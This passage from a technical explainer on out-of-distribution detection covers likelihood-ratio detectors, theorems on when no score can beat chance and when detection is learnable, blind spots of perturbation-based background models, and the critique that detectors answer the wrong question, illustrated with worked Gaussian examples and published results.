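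If separate experts all modelled features from the same encoder, the system would have to run the encoder only once per image, and the experts' scores would be comparable. The experts could also share a background model. But the encoder would have to preserve whatever distinguishes each source, including sources added later. An encoder like DINO, which barely separated tumours from normal tissue, would be a poor basis for a tissue expert, and replacing it would mean retraining every other expert on the new features.

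## What likelihood ratios cannot guarantee

Every detector described so far misses some kinds of unfamiliar input, and better models would prevent only some of these failures. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attributed the high likelihoods of house numbers to estimation error, but they also proved that even a perfect model of the familiar data cannot guarantee better detection than guessing unless the engineer assumes something about the unfamiliar inputs.

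### No score works against every alternative

Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, and let s(x) be any score that a detector computes from a single input x, such as a likelihood, a distance from the typical set or a log-likelihood ratio. The theorem requires only that different inputs sometimes share a score. There is then a distribution Q, different from P, for which the detector's AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if the detector uses exact knowledge of P.

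The proof constructs such a Q:

1. For each score t that several inputs share, choose a set A_t that contains some of those inputs but not all of them.
2. To draw an input from Q, first draw a score t from the distribution of scores under P.
3. Then draw one of the inputs with score t, as P would, but make those in A_t less likely by a fixed factor and the others more likely to compensate.

Step 3 makes the sets A_t less probable under Q than under P, so the two distributions differ, but their scores have the same distribution because of step 2. Any rule that flags inputs by score alone therefore flags inputs from P and Q equally often, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

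Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian P centred at zero, with the same variance in every direction. Whenever the two coordinates of a draw have opposite signs, they flip the sign of the second. The resulting source never produces points in two of the four quadrants. But flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so its density under P stays the same, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish the source from P. A likelihood ratio against this particular source would reach an AUROC of 0.75, the highest possible.

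A detector can do worse than chance on some sources. Suppose Q, the source to be detected, produces only in-distribution inputs that the detector scores as less strange than the median. If no two scores are equal, the AUROC is 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

One could object that these sources produce only inputs that P could also have produced, and that few users want to detect those. The theorem leaves open whether a detector could handle every source that shares no inputs with P. A detector with an exact model of P could do this by flagging every input with zero density under P, but the difficulty returns when the detector has to learn P from examples.

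### How the alternative sets the ranking

Suppose the familiar source is N(0, 1). The log-likelihood ratio of the alternative to the familiar source is 4x − 8 if the alternative is N(4, 1), and −4x − 8 if it is N(−4, 1).

| Alternative | Log ratio at x = 3 | Log ratio at x = −2 | Stranger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 4 | −16 | 3 |
| N(−4, 1) | −20 | 0 | −2 |

Each ranking is optimal for its own alternative, and no amount of data from N(0, 1) can show which one to use. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test for N(4, 1) flags inputs above 2.33. This includes 95.3 percent of the inputs from N(4, 1) and practically none from N(−4, 1).

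In one dimension, an engineer can guard against both alternatives with little loss of detection. Flagging values beyond 2.58 in either direction has the same false-alarm rate and catches 92.3 percent of inputs from either alternative. The loss is much larger in many dimensions. Suppose familiar inputs come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and unfamiliar ones from the same Gaussian with its centre moved by 4 units. If the engineer knows the direction of the shift, the test again catches 95.3 percent of unfamiliar inputs. If every direction is equally likely, the best test flags inputs far from the centre, which is equivalent to thresholding the density. It catches only about 1.7 percent.

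Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a general result of this kind for classical tests of whether data fit a given distribution. Any such test has high power only against departures in a finite number of directions, and the choice of test determines these directions. Detectors that use a classifier's internal features also depend on which departures are assumed. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), different assumptions about the OOD distribution lead to different ways of transforming the features.

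### Assumptions that make detection learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a detector can learn its task from familiar examples alone. They adapt probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework from learning theory. The learner is given a set of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, but not which pair applies. Detection is learnable if, for every pair in the set, the learner's error approaches the lowest achievable as the number of familiar examples grows.

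The two Gaussian alternatives show why this can fail. Suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar and come from either N(4, 1) or N(−4, 1). The best rule for a known alternative is wrong 2.3 percent of the time, but no single rule has an error below 3.2 percent in both cases. Collecting more training examples cannot remove this difference, because they come from N(0, 1) in either case.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the set of possible problems includes every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Under some conditions, it is not learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It becomes learnable under more restrictive assumptions, which they argue can hold for images if the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

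Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. They distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Uniform learnability means that a number of examples known in advance is enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability means that the learner eventually succeeds, but the number of examples it will need can't be known in advance.

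| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The sources share no inputs | No | No |
| The sources are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No shared inputs, and one source's density changes at a limited rate | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No shared inputs, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
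| As in the previous row, and the familiar source has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The most surprising result is in the top row. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, no learner can keep its expected error below 25 percent on every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that could have produced its examples. There are infinitely many such pairs, however many familiar examples the learner has. If it accepts any region beyond the examples, the unfamiliar source may lie there, but if it accepts almost nothing beyond them, it rejects new familiar inputs.

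The learner can solve this problem if it knows that unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones. It can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule misses no unfamiliar inputs, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Nearest-neighbour detectors work on a similar principle. Garov and Chaudhuri note that such gaps between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can appear in the features of a suitably trained network, which is consistent with the good results of nearest-neighbour detectors on learned features.

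Even a uniform guarantee may require an impractical number of examples. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one value. Each training image then covers a cube 0.2 wide. Covering every possible 32×32 colour image would take 5³⁰⁷² training images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. Real photographs occupy far less of the space, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less.

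The assumption that densities change gradually partly supports Bishop's density threshold. If the familiar density cannot change faster than a known rate and the familiar and unfamiliar sources share no inputs, the familiar density must be low near any unfamiliar input, so the learner can estimate it and accept only regions where it is high enough. If only the unfamiliar density is known to change gradually, the learner instead accepts small regions around the training examples.

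In-distribution examples alone cannot confirm any assumption about the out-of-distribution source. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and perhaps because the samples are "average-case". Results on average-case samples do not cover inputs that an adversary chooses in order to evade the detector.

### Blind spots of perturbed backgrounds

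The perturbed-data method of Ren and colleagues also relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. The ratio cancels whatever properties the perturbation leaves unchanged, so it cannot detect inputs that differ only in those properties. In the made-up DNA example, a sequence with the correct motif but 90 G's and C's in its background has a log ratio of 5.8, the same as a familiar sequence with 70.

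Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that proposed WAIC, found a blind spot of this kind in images in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*. They trained variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and used celebrity portraits as the unfamiliar images, multiplying the portraits' brightness by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. They trained the background models on images altered by random noise or by one of three kinds of blurring. DCT and SVD blurring are named after the mathematical transforms they use. The table gives the AUROC.

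| Score | 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Ratio, random noise | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
| Ratio, DCT blur | 0.822 | 0.562 | 0.373 | 0.459 | 0.371 |
| Ratio, SVD blur | 0.575 | 0.440 | 0.324 | 0.630 | 0.524 |
| ROSE | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

At normal brightness, all four ratios did worse than guessing. With Gaussian blur, the ratio detected dark portraits well but ranked bright ones almost completely backwards. With random noise, it did the opposite. An engineer who tested only dark or only bright portraits would therefore choose a ratio that fails on the other kind.

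Choi and colleagues explain that blurring and noise leave an image's overall brightness unchanged. The main and background models are therefore trained on the same range of brightness, and nothing in training makes them assign different likelihoods to images outside it. The reversal between blur and noise probably has another cause, which the experiment doesn't test. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.2 also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, so dark portraits are smoother. A background model should therefore fit them comparatively well if it was trained on blurred images and badly if it was trained on noisy ones.

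A detector that doesn't use likelihood ratios, but instead trains networks to separate familiar images from altered copies, was just as unstable. With random noise, its AUROC rose from 0.010 on the darkest portraits to 0.950 on the brightest.

ROSE, the researchers' own score, estimates how much adding the test image to the training data would change the model's parameters, and flags images that would change them a lot. It uses no perturbed data. ROSE performed best at every brightness level in the table, but its developers also designed this test, and the impossibility theorem applies to ROSE too.

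### Tuning on one unfamiliar dataset

Developers often choose a detector's settings by testing it on one OOD dataset, then report results on another. This can inflate the results if the two datasets differ from the familiar data in similar ways. Suppose the familiar source is N(0, 1) and the only setting is whether to flag high or low values. Tuning on N(4, 1) selects high values. The detector then has an AUROC of 0.9998 if the reported results use N(5, 1), but 0.002 if they use N(−4, 1).

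Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured a similar effect on image features. Their detector used ImageNet as the familiar data and measured how far an image's features were from those of the nearest class. Using both familiar and unfamiliar features, they selected the 32 directions that best distinguished ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. This improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made the detector clearly worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

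The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an extra class, "unfamiliar", whose training examples were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method would therefore look good or bad depending on which classes they tested.

More varied examples of the alternative should help. Zhang and Wischik discuss earlier experiments in which a large collection of real images represented the alternative better than altered copies of the familiar data did. They suspect the collection is more similar to the test sets or overlaps with their domains. If so, it would lose part of its advantage on kinds of input it doesn't contain. They consider it an open question how well any such substitute carries over to new sources.

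### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues go further and argue that most OOD detectors do not test what their users want to know, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. They mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers. Some of these test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and others test whether the classifier's label is uncertain.

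The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance in feature space. The AUROC was only 0.537, because the training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats. A classifier's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an image is out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them, although they are in-distribution. It can also be confident about striped textures that belong to none of its classes.

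#### When a worse density model detects better

Using a generative model avoids the question about labels, but Li and colleagues argue that a density p(x) still doesn't give the probability that x is OOD. In their example, the familiar source is N(0, 1), the unfamiliar one is N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1). The model matches the familiar source exactly when μ is 0, but detection improves as μ moves towards minus infinity. The table works out three cases and adds a second unfamiliar source, N(−2, 1).

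| Model | Loss in average log-likelihood (nats) | AUROC on N(2, 1) | AUROC on N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| N(−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| N(−10, 1) | 50 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving the model to the left makes it rank higher values as more anomalous, as the likelihood ratio against N(2, 1) does. The wrong model does better only because its error happens to contain information about the alternative. If the unfamiliar source is on the left instead, the same error ruins the detector. The example is therefore a reason to model the alternative explicitly, not to prefer inaccurate density models in general.

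Li and colleagues found similar effects in trained models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to ImageNet features, with one Gaussian per class, and gradually replaced its covariance with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as the fit to familiar images worsened. Among RealNVP flows trained on celebrity portraits, those with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

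Ding and colleagues found the opposite with DINOv2 features, where diffusion models that fit better were also better detectors. A model's fit to familiar data evidently does not reliably predict how well it will detect unfamiliar data.

#### The diffusion transformer

The 2025 critique also covers a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer (DiT). Li and colleagues scored images by the diffusion loss of a DiT trained on ImageNet, which approximates a bound on the log-likelihood. DiT did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on textures.

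The researchers then added noise to texture images and had DiT remove it. DiT often reconstructed the textures accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. Because it can denoise images from outside its training distribution, a low loss doesn't show that an image is in-distribution.

### What a ratio does answer

Zhang and Wischik had already given what is probably the best reply to this criticism in 2022. They regard the likelihood ratio as the principled way to detect OOD inputs because it measures which of two stated distributions explains an input better. Li and colleagues' own argument supports this view, since the probability that an input is OOD depends on this ratio.

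On this view, many detectors differ mainly in what they substitute for the unknown p_out, such as a constant, a model of perturbed data or a compressor. Another method uses a model that processes only small patches of an image at a time. Its ratio tests whether an input has the large-scale structure of the familiar data as well as plausible local detail.

Stating the alternative can reveal that a detector answers an odd question. Zhang and Wischik show that flagging inputs with an uncertain label is equivalent to a ratio test against

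p_out(x) ∝ e^(H(x)) · p_in(x)

where H(x) is the entropy of the classifier's label probabilities. With ten classes, e^(H(x)) ranges from 1 for a certain label to 10 for a completely uncertain one. The implied alternative is therefore the familiar data again, with ambiguous images up to ten times as heavily represented. It gives no probability to any input that the familiar source could not produce. This is a strange description of a new source, though a sensible one of inputs that are hard to label.

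The reply is sound, but the engineer still has to choose the alternative, and the resulting test may not answer the user's question. A ratio to a parent language model shows whether a specialised model predicts a text better than a general one does, which is close to what a developer needs to know when choosing between them. A ratio to a compressor shows whether a network encodes an image in fewer bits than a file format does, but few users want to know that for its own sake.

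#### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Users may want to detect inputs from a different source, inputs from a class that was absent in training, or inputs on which a downstream model will make a mistake. These groups only partly overlap. The table illustrates them for a network that diagnoses chest X-rays from one hospital.

| Input | Different source | New class | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
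| X-ray from another hospital's machine, read correctly | Yes | No | No |
| X-ray from another hospital's machine, misread | Yes | No | Yes |
| X-ray showing a disease absent from the training labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous X-ray from the original hospital, misread | No | No | Yes |

A likelihood ratio directly measures only the evidence about which source an input came from, and only relative to the alternative that the engineer has modelled. If p_out describes X-rays from the other hospital, the ratio is evidence about whether an image came from there. The same limits apply when a router compares experts.

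A likelihood ratio can detect a new class only if that class is what distinguishes the two distributions. Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Judged by density, every dog looks much more unusual than every cat, although both are familiar and the user may only want to detect other animals. A background model with the same relative frequencies of breeds would cancel this difference. Zhang and Wischik propose defining the meaningful content of familiar data as the features that the alternative distribution lacks. This makes the ratio consistent with the definition, but someone still has to choose an alternative that lacks the right features.

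A ratio of input densities contains no information about the downstream model's mistakes. The test would flag the same X-rays for two networks that misread different ones, because p_in and p_out don't depend on either network. An unusual source often causes errors, as the wrong sampling rate did for EEG recordings, but a network may handle a new source well. Li and colleagues argue that for mild changes, such as noise or a different hospital's equipment, users may prefer a model that keeps working to one that raises an alarm. Improving detection can conflict with keeping the model accurate under such changes. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about an auxiliary set of images improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered or differently sourced images of the familiar classes.
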